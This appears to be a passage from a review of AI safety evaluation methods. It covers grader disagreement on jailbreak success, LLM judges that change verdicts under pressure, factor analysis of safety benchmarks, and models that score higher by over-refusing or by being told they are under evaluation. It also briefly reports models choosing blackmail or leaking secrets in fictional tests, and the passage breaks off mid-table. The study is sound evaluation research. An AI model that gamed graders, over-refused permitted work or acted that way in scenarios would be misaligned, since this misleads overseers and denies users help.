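Knowing exactly how often individual agents make a certain choice may not be enough to predict what a group will achieve. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. With OpenAI's Sol, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to an option called A when they shared a number and 158 when they did not, but these requests were distributed differently across the groups. None of the 24 groups with a shared number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

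Neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor *Worse Together* gives a factor for converting a single agent's score into a team's, and their results suggest that no general factor exists. On the sepsis task, a Mythos Preview team in its original form scored 59.5 points below the single agent, but with a written specification and a safety lead it scored 24.7 points above. The studies therefore don't show that teams are inherently less safe. Neither included an outside attacker, so they also don't show how a team would respond to jailbreaks or prompt injections. A company that plans to use a team has to test that team with the size, roles and means of communication it will have in deployment.

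## The same answers marked by different graders

Unlike a new attacker, scaffold or team, a new grader doesn't change what a model writes, so a tester can have two graders mark the same stored responses and attribute any difference in the score to the marking. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* with Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often they succeed.

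### One scan, two graders

Researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models (Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own graders marked them first. Most of these graders use fixed rules to look for certain words or patterns, such as a refusal phrase. Then a language model, Grok 4.1, marked the same responses using general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

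The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

To check which grader was wrong when they disagreed, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, mark the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time, and Garak's graders agreed with it 72% of the time. In the category with 97% disagreement, Garak's grader agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time. But Garak's graders did better than Grok in four categories, and replacing them in 17 categories gave slightly higher accuracy than replacing them in all 22.

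These figures measure agreement with another model, which may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. As a check, the first author marked 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 marked a success where the author marked a failure.

Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the grader. This is a worst case, because their margin is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If half of those disagreements went each way, the two graders would report the same rate. They don't say whether the three models ranked differently under the two graders.

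### From first place to last

Nguyen and colleagues do report changes of order, though between attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests per model, and used three graders. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A small classifier, the one from Huang and colleagues' jailbreak study, estimated how harmful each response was. Finally, the larger model Qwen3 30B followed published instructions, StrongREJECT, which ask whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. These are the average success rates over the three models:

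| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Apart from ICA, which did badly with every grader, the attacks rank in almost exactly the opposite order under Qwen3 and the keyword rule. The attack that uses less common languages came first under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses to this attack that a scoring model had picked for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English, so the response contained no refusal but gave no help either.

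Which grader is stricter depends on the attack, so differences in overall strictness can't explain the table. The classifier found far more successes than Qwen3 for the language attack but none for DeepInception, where Qwen3 found 37.3%.

One weakness is that four of the attacks produced several responses per goal, and each grader chose among them differently. Nguyen and colleagues also can't fully document that all three graders received the same candidates. The other four attacks (GCG, DeepInception, AutoDAN and ICA) produced only one response per goal, and their order still changed with the grader. Among these four, GCG fell from first under the classifier to third under Qwen3, while DeepInception rose from last to first. PAP's first place under Qwen3 is somewhat suspect because PAP also uses Qwen3 30B to write its attacks.

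The order of the three models was more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Llama 2 was the safest and Vicuna the least safe under every grader. Attacks succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama 2 under the keyword rule and the classifier, and nearly five times as often under Qwen3. On a single attack, however, the order could depend on the grader. With PAIR, Llama 2 had the highest success rate of the three models under the classifier (60%) and the lowest under Qwen3 (8%).

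### How a grader's errors enter the score

Two kinds of error affect an attack success rate. Let $a$ be the true success rate, the share of responses that an ideal expert would count as successes. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the grader catches. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the responses and add $\text{TPR}\times a$ to the score. Failures make up the remaining $1-a$ and add $\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$. The expected score is therefore

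$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

This holds for one response per goal, not for at-least-one-in-K rates.

The formula shows where the scores of 60% and 46% come from in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two systems with the same true success rate of 0.5, which we can call P and Q. On P, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the expected score is

$$0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

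On Q, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, which gives

$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46.$$

P looks 14 points worse than Q because the grader's errors on P are mostly false alarms, while its errors on Q are mostly missed successes. A reader told only that the grader is 80% accurate on both systems would not know this.

If the TPR and FPR are the same for two models with true rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, subtracting one expected score from the other gives

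$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_1-a_2).$$

The order is then right on average as long as the grader's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR), but the measured gap is smaller than the real one. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a real gap of 20 points is measured as 12.

This matters for Franco's tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which counted a jailbreak only if four of five graders agreed. Franco argues that using the same panel for every model leaves the gaps between models intact. But grading errors shrink the gaps even if the panel has the same error rates for every model, and using the same panel doesn't guarantee that it will. Franco also rechecks the order of the models at every threshold from one grader to all five. This would show whether the order depends on how strict the panel is, but it wouldn't detect a mistake that all five graders make about the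 same model.

### Error rates measured on real responses

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published graders on the same human-labelled responses. One set contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. On this set, the grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes really were.

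Mu's figures imply that this grader caught 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms. It would report a success rate of 25.8% when the true rate was 22.1%. The error is small because the misses offset most of the false alarms, which might not happen with another model's responses. The best grader, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. By the same calculation, it made 16 errors, compared with 48 for the JailbreakBench grader. Mu ran both graders on the same underlying model, so the grading procedure matters as well as the model that carries it out.

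Measured error rates don't always carry over from one set of responses to another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from an industry consortium, tested their grader against human labels. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. By the formula, it should report a rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never gives an unsafe answer. But across eight models the benchmark reports average unsafe rates of 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. Solving the formula for the true rate under attack gives

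$$a=\frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379}\approx-0.42,$$

which is impossible. The grader must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, which came from only 15 requests. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

Maple and colleagues say that absolute rates should not be taken as precise, but that grading each model relative to a reference model offsets some of the error they share. Based on the formula, it seems to offset less than one might hope, because false alarms push ratios towards 1. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% for the reference model and 20% for another model, and the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on both. The scores are then 14% and 26%. The second model's true unsafe rate is four times the reference's, but its measured rate is less than twice as high, so on the MLCommons scale it would get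 "Fair" instead of "Poor".

### Errors that differ between models

Unequal error rates are the more serious problem when comparing models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two graders often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, though this rarely happened with other models.

They also cite a case from the same work in which changing the grader reversed the ranking of two models. When a fixed rule graded the answers, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded them, the rates were 64% and 36%. A buyer would therefore have preferred Haiku under the fixed rule and Sonnet under ChatGPT's grading.

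A grader's bias can also depend on its relation to the model it marks. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B counted its own responses as successful attacks more often than any other grader did, but counted those of Gemma 4 31B less often than most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders' verdicts with human labels on responses to various attacks. Their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model, and in harder conditions it fell close to chance.

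A change of grader doesn't always change the conclusion. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of a safety filter, four graders marked the same stored responses from 40 test conditions. They disagreed about how often attacks succeeded, partly because they differed on whether the outline of an attack without its harmful content should count as a success. But under all four graders, the change being studied moved the success rate in the same direction, by a statistically significant amount. The study compared two versions of an attack on the same models. A grader has less opportunity to treat the two sides differently in that kind of comparison than in one between models.

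Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report a grader's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak. If the errors differ, testers can use them to correct the scores, but they need enough human labels for every model they compare. The same precaution applies when both the test and the type of grader change, as they did between Gringras's multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

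### Arguing with the grader

A language model used as a grader can also change its verdict under pressure. Dutta and Moharir measured how often in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026). For each of 100 prompts from two standard chatbot tests, they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which of two answers was better, then asked again in several ways without changing the answers.

The graders changed two of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again, and none when neutrally asked to reconsider. Dutta and Moharir then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer a particular answer. The graders changed 49% of their verdicts when every challenge favoured the answer they had just rejected, and appeals to authority changed 74%.

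Most of these changes (64%) made the grading worse. The graders changed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't, but about two thirds of the verdicts had matched to begin with. When Dutta and Moharir ranked the models that had written the answers, six of the eight entries changed position after the challenges. The confidence scores were no warning of this, because the graders rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 on every verdict.

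In this design, agreeing with the challenger always means changing the verdict. The design therefore shows how easily a challenger can overturn a verdict, but not whether the challenger controls the final verdict. Dutta and Moharir ran a second version in which they chose the favoured answer regardless of the grader's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the answer the grader had already picked. A grader that gave in to the challenger as often as before would change about half as many verdicts, or roughly 25%. In the second version, 19.4% of verdicts changed.

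The rest of the results don't fit this explanation, although that match looks good. If the graders had been giving in, their verdicts should have moved about 19 points towards the answer the challenger favoured. Instead, they chose it 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after a neutral request. So they changed about 18% of the verdicts that the challenger opposed and about 21% of those that the challenger supported. They seem to have reacted to the pressure itself more than to what the challenger wanted.

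The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier 49%, since both figures describe challenges to the grader's own verdict. The two experiments must have differed in something besides the choice of favoured answer, such as the wording of the challenges or the pairs of answers. Similar challenges elsewhere may therefore succeed more or less often than 49% of the time.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer graders may behave differently. The task was also to choose the better of two answers, not to decide whether a response was harmful. In most safety tests nobody challenges the grader's verdict, so the results matter most for procedures that let graders debate a case or let someone appeal. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) proposes a useful comparison for such procedures, in which a model sees the same objection either as a user's reply or side by side with its original answer.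 If the model accepts the objection only when it comes as a user's reply, a procedure could avoid the problem by presenting objections side by side.

### The Evaluation Robustness Score

Dutta and Moharir sum up a grader's resistance to pressure in one number, the Evaluation Robustness Score:

$$\text{ERS}=1-(0.5\,PS+0.5\,DS).$$

$PS$ is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. $DS$ is the increase in how often the grader chooses the favoured answer compared with a neutral request, or zero if the change is negative. The weights of 0.5 are the researchers' choice.

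When every challenge opposed the first verdict, $PS$ and $DS$ were both about 0.49, and the score was 0.51. But in that design the two terms count the same changes twice, because a verdict can only change towards the favoured answer. In the second design, $PS$ was 0.194 and $DS$ was zero, so

$$\text{ERS}=1-0.5\times0.194=0.903.$$

The same two graders can therefore look fragile or highly robust. A score of 0.903 also sounds better than it is, as four imaginary graders show. Each faces challenges that favour the grader's own first choice half of the time:

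| What the grader does after a challenge | $PS$ | $DS$ | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its verdict | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Picks an answer by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always picks the favoured answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always reverses its verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A grader that decides by coin toss still scores 0.75. A grader that always gives the verdict the challenger asks for gets the same score as one that always reverses its own verdict, although anyone could get a chosen result from the first by naming it. A grader that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score even if every verdict is wrong.

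The average also doesn't show which kind of pressure works. In the second design, appeals to authority, which claimed that experts disagree, changed 31.7% of verdicts. If Dutta and Moharir used the three kinds of challenge equally often, the other two changed only about 13% on average. Calculated separately, the score would be at most 0.84 for appeals to authority and, if $DS$ is zero there too, about 0.93 for the others. These scores look close even though appeals to authority overturned verdicts more than twice as often.

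## Eight safety benchmarks and the search for a common factor

Gringras had too few models to tell whether a composite of four safety benchmarks ranks them reliably. Such a composite makes most sense if the benchmarks all measure the same trait, because their separate errors then partly cancel out.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such a trait in eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, each a single question or request. They tested up to 192 models and analysed the results with item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for tests of people.

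### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives each model $m$ an ability, $\theta_m$, and predicts its chance of passing item $j$ as

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, $a_j$, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with ability 0.5 passes it 50% of the time, and a model with ability 1.5 passes it 88% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the second model would pass 62% of the time, and the item would separate the two models much less.

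A program estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination together from the table of passes and failures. Items that almost every model passes or fails add little information, so a short test can leave them out. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten items per model, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking.

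"Ability" is an awkward word here because passing an item means giving the response that the benchmark rewards. For a harmful request that is usually a refusal, and for a harmless one it is an answer. A model that refused everything would therefore have very high ability on benchmarks of harmful requests and very low ability on benchmarks of harmless ones.

### From eight abilities to three factors

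Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, so each model got eight abilities. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why the eight abilities rise and fall together. On a standard scale, it writes model $m$'s ability on benchmark $k$ as

$$\theta_{mk}=\lambda_{k1}F_{m1}+\lambda_{k2}F_{m2}+\dots+\varepsilon_{mk}.$$

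Each $F$ is the model's score on one factor, each $\lambda$ is the loading that links the benchmark to that factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the factors don't explain. If two benchmarks both load 0.9 on the same factor and on nothing else, models' abilities on the two should correlate at $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. The method searches for loadings that reproduce all 28 pairwise correlations between benchmarks as closely as possible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors and allowed them to correlate.

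| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (opposite direction) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Similarity score |
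| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Text matching |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65.

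The factor names are only approximate. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet it groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks graded by text matching, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarize the loadings and would need further evidence to be validated.

### What 77% of the variance means

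The three factors explain 77% of the variance in the eight abilities across the 134 models. If the eight benchmarks were unrelated, any three of them would account for only 37.5%, because each contributes an eighth of the total. The benchmarks therefore overlap a lot, and three numbers summarise a model's eight abilities fairly well.

The 77% figure does not mean that the factors explain 77% of a model's answers or 77% of its safety. Each model answered each item once, and no attacker tried again after a refusal, so the result provides little evidence about persistent attacks. The figure also doesn't measure reliability, unlike Gringras's generalizability coefficient, which estimates how well a ranking would hold up on other benchmarks.

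The figure also depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. Five of the eight test refusal of harmful requests, so a large refusal factor was likely from the start. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found much less overlap when they ran three benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and a standard test detected no common factor, though 18 models are too few to rule one out. Llama 3.1 8B ranked best of the 18 at avoiding harmful tasks and second-worst at resisting prompt injection. Its top ranking may be partly due to incompetence, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

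Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are also unsure whether the right number of factors is two or three. Two factors explain 69% of the variance, and a third adds only 8 percentage points. One measure of fit reaches its usual threshold only with three factors, but some of the other checks favour two. A single factor explains 47% and fits badly by every criterion they used, so they conclude that no single safety ability can summarise the suite.

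A one-factor model fitted to all the items gave loadings of +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The closest these benchmarks come to a common factor is therefore a tendency to refuse, which most of them reward and OR-Bench-Hard penalises.

This also makes some composites hard to interpret. A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions, and 25 well-chosen items recover its ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the correlation to 0.96. The reversed composite is a very good measure of refusal strictness, but few users would want a developer to maximise it, because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests.

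### How refusing more can raise a score

Let $h$ be the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and $k$ the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. A composite with weight $w$ on harmful requests is

$$S=wh+(1-w)k.$$

The models in this table are invented. Harmful requests have a weight of 5/6 because, without TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC, the suite has five tests of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, and a plain average weights each test equally.

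| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score, $w=1/2$ | Score, $w=5/6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 90% | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| Stricter version | 98% | 60% | 79.0 | 91.7 |
| Model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 83.3 |

The stricter version gains 18 points on harmful requests and loses 30 on harmless ones, so it scores higher than the original when $18w>30(1-w)$, which means $w$ is above 62.5%. Above about 82%, even the model that refuses everything scores higher than the original. A developer who trained a model to maximize the composite with $w=5/6$ (about 83%) could therefore raise its score by making the product much less useful.

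Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark shows how this choice affects the ranking of real models. It ranks models by a risk score from 0 to 100 and also lists the share of harmless requests each model refuses. Among 26 older models for which it lists both figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, 12.96, but refuses 21.07% of harmless requests. DeepSeek R1 has the highest risk score, 74.39, and refuses only 0.49%. If the two figures counted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would drop from first to ninth. It keeps first place only if the risk score gets more than about 82% of the weight.

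A blanket answer can also do well on a test that includes harmless cases. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, labelling every record "unsafe" earns

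$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With $\pi=0.527$, that is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records instead would give the blanket answer a score of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

A developer might be able to raise a model's score without retraining it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a system prompt saying that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Using this prompt on every HarmBench item raised the median estimated ability by 1.69. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that increase would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 84%.

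They also tested whether an auditor could spot this from the pattern of answers. Their statistic flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. It caught 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which the caution applied to everything, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model with its own earlier ability caught 84% of the uniform runs, but that check requires a result from before the change.

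### Evidence that developers optimise for safety scores

Showing that a developer could raise a score this way is much easier than showing that one has. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team demonstrated the mechanism by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on whether a safety classifier accepted its output. With reasoning off, the share of safe responses on a test of harmful requests rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Its results in mathematics, programming and science barely changed, so ordinary tests of ability would have shown little sign of the change.

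The team had expected this and also tried a reward that favoured helpful answers and penalised refusals. With that reward, the model gave safe responses 86.5% of the time and refused only 5.3% of requests. The experiment shows that optimising for safety alone can make a model refuse too often, and that the developer gave up some of the safety score to avoid this.

People who build benchmarks expect developers to optimise for them. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind *AILuminate* (2025), gives developers a practice set and keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret. It holds more prompts in reserve to rotate into the test and check for overfitting, which is when a model does better on familiar prompts than on new ones. It also hides the details of its grader, because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score with a model that isn't perfectly safe. These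 precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence that anyone has cheated.

A model whose score falls sharply on new prompts would be better evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports something like this for guard models, the classifiers that screen requests. Qwen3Guard-8B handled 91.0% of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The study calls this consistent with severe overfitting. However, the new prompts also hid their purpose in context, which makes them harder to classify. Nemotron-Safety-8B, which was much weaker on the public prompts, fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Both classifiers kept about 37% of their public accuracy, as might happen if the new prompts were harder for all classifiers.

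*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared 14 chat models on the prompts of a 2024 benchmark and on newly written versions of them. On a scale where 1 means the model always refuses, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new versions. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, which moved it from fourth place to ninth, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49. Training on the old prompts could explain such large drops, but so could a particular weakness to the new style, which Naphade and colleagues designed to be more realistic and harder to refuse. Llama 3 8B fell by 0.09 even though Meta released it before the 2024 benchmark came out, so a model can fall that much without having trained on the benchmark.

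None of these studies documents a developer tuning a released chat model to a public safety benchmark. The closest cases are the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, because developers had trained some of them on known attacks. As with the invented model A, testing earlier versions of a model or using new prompts of equal difficulty would give stronger evidence. Testing harmless requests as well would show whether a model had scored better by refusing more requests of every kind.

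### An audit of HarmBench

HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of them seem to test whether models refuse dangerous requests, but on three of those, models pass 92% to 94% of items on average, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separates them well, with an average of 67%. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether its score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

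They used results from 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the results and used item response theory to predict them from the rest. The best version with one ability assigned the true outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%. A version with a separate ability for each kind of item raised this to 77%, and the improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data.

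The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Yet these items make up a quarter of the HarmBench score. After Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions a little.

Stewart and colleagues then compared developers. If one ability determined the results, two equally able models should have the same chance of passing any given item, no matter who built them. The researchers sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the odds of passing each item within each band. To set a threshold for chance differences, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference. The difference between developers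 exceeded that threshold on 13 of the 398 items. When they instead matched the models on their ability for the relevant kind of item, it exceeded the threshold on only one.

Combining different kinds of item can produce such differences. Suppose one developer's models are good at declining copyright requests and average at declining direct ones, while another's are the reverse. Their overall abilities may be equal, and comparing them on that basis would flag items of both kinds. If we compared only models that were equally good on copyright items, the developer would no longer matter for those items.

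The drop from 13 items to one fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate abilities come from the same items under test, so they can absorb real differences between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer are often closely related.

The audit wasn't designed to detect optimisation, and it would miss the most obvious kind, which is training on every HarmBench item. A developer that did this would raise its models' estimated ability, and the audit would then match them with other high-ability models. Training on only some items would be easier to detect. Similarly, the audit flagged no items between closed and open models, even though closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open ones 50.7%.

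### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. To measure how often this might happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) combined the results of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variance in those tests across 26 chat models. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

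About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on such benchmarks and present them as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The scores can rise even if nobody has worked on safety or tuned the model to the benchmarks.

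By contrast, more capable models did somewhat worse on three jailbreak tests, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, and clearly worse on sycophancy, at −0.67. An average of TruthfulQA and a jailbreak test would therefore combine a score that tends to rise with capability and one that tends to fall. TruthfulQA's link to capability may also help explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found truthfulness unrelated to refusal strictness, though they did not test this.

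The 2024 correlations come from models of that time, and the results of later studies are less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents use dangerous tools, found only a weak relationship between this tendency and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most likely to use such tools.

Wang and colleagues found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. They also compared a combined MMLU and GPQA score with two kinds of behaviour outside the agent benchmarks. Among 21 models, those with higher scores were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation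 of −0.44 with safe behaviour), while resistance to jailbreaks was nearly unrelated to the score (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, and the changes were within the range of chance.

Small samples make such correlations easy to misread. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

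## What evaluators report instead of one number

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. As a start, they suggest that testers call pass-or-fail rates observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because readers may apply a probability to situations that nobody tested.

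Most other proposals would either have evaluators report more of the results behind a score or change how those results are combined. Which kind helps depends on what is wrong with the score. Reporting separate rates for single messages and conversations would show the difference between the invented models A and B, but it would not correct for a grader that makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

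### Separate rates for each protocol

Conley and Chang want evaluators to publish single-turn and multi-turn rates side by side. They suggest that buyers commission an independent multi-turn test if a vendor doesn't disclose both. They also ask vendors to document how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. Buyers of Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, would have had good reason to want this information.

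They also propose three routine checks. One is to publish the attack success rate for each of five conversational strategies with every release. This would reveal a model that resists four strategies but fails against the fifth, but the check needs more data than Cisco collected. Cisco ran 466 attacks per model, or about 93 per strategy if spread evenly, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Finer breakdowns are less precise, because most cells in Cisco's grid of models and content categories contain five attacks, and the rate in such a cell can only be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang warn readers about these cells and want other evaluators to label small samples too.

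Another check would hold a release for review if the model got more than 3 points worse on any of the three most successful single-message techniques or the three most successful content types. The threshold is 3 points because no model's single-turn rate had a margin of error above 2.11 points. But that margin applies to a rate based on all 2,006 messages, and a single technique accounts for only some of them. Suppose a technique has 100 messages and a true success rate of 30% on both the old and the new release. If the two results vary independently, chance alone produces a rise of more than 3 points about 30% of the time. Six independent checks like this would raise at least one false alarm in nearly nine releases out of ten. Sending identical messages to both releases would reduce the noise, but small groups would probably still need a wider threshold.

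The remaining check sends a model to a human reviewer if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of Cisco's 15 models. This identifies models whose single-turn rate is a poor summary, not necessarily unsafe ones. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all. It would not flag a model that failed 80% of the time in both tests, and it does not flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold from a very low start.

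For repeated attempts, evaluators can publish a curve of the success rate against the number of attempts. This needn't take much extra testing, because a test that allows 100 attempts per goal also records how many goals the attacker achieved within one, ten or 50. Readers can then choose the number of attempts that fits the attacker they worry about, and see whether two models' curves cross. Anthropic's prompt injection results give two points on such a curve, the rates for one attempt and for either 15 or 200.

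### Combining two rates

The ranking of the models depends on how the evaluator combines Cisco's two rates. The table shows four ways to combine them, in per cent or percentage points. Pooling counts every attack equally, so single messages make up about 81% of the total.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Pooled | Plain mean | Worse of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 26.2 |
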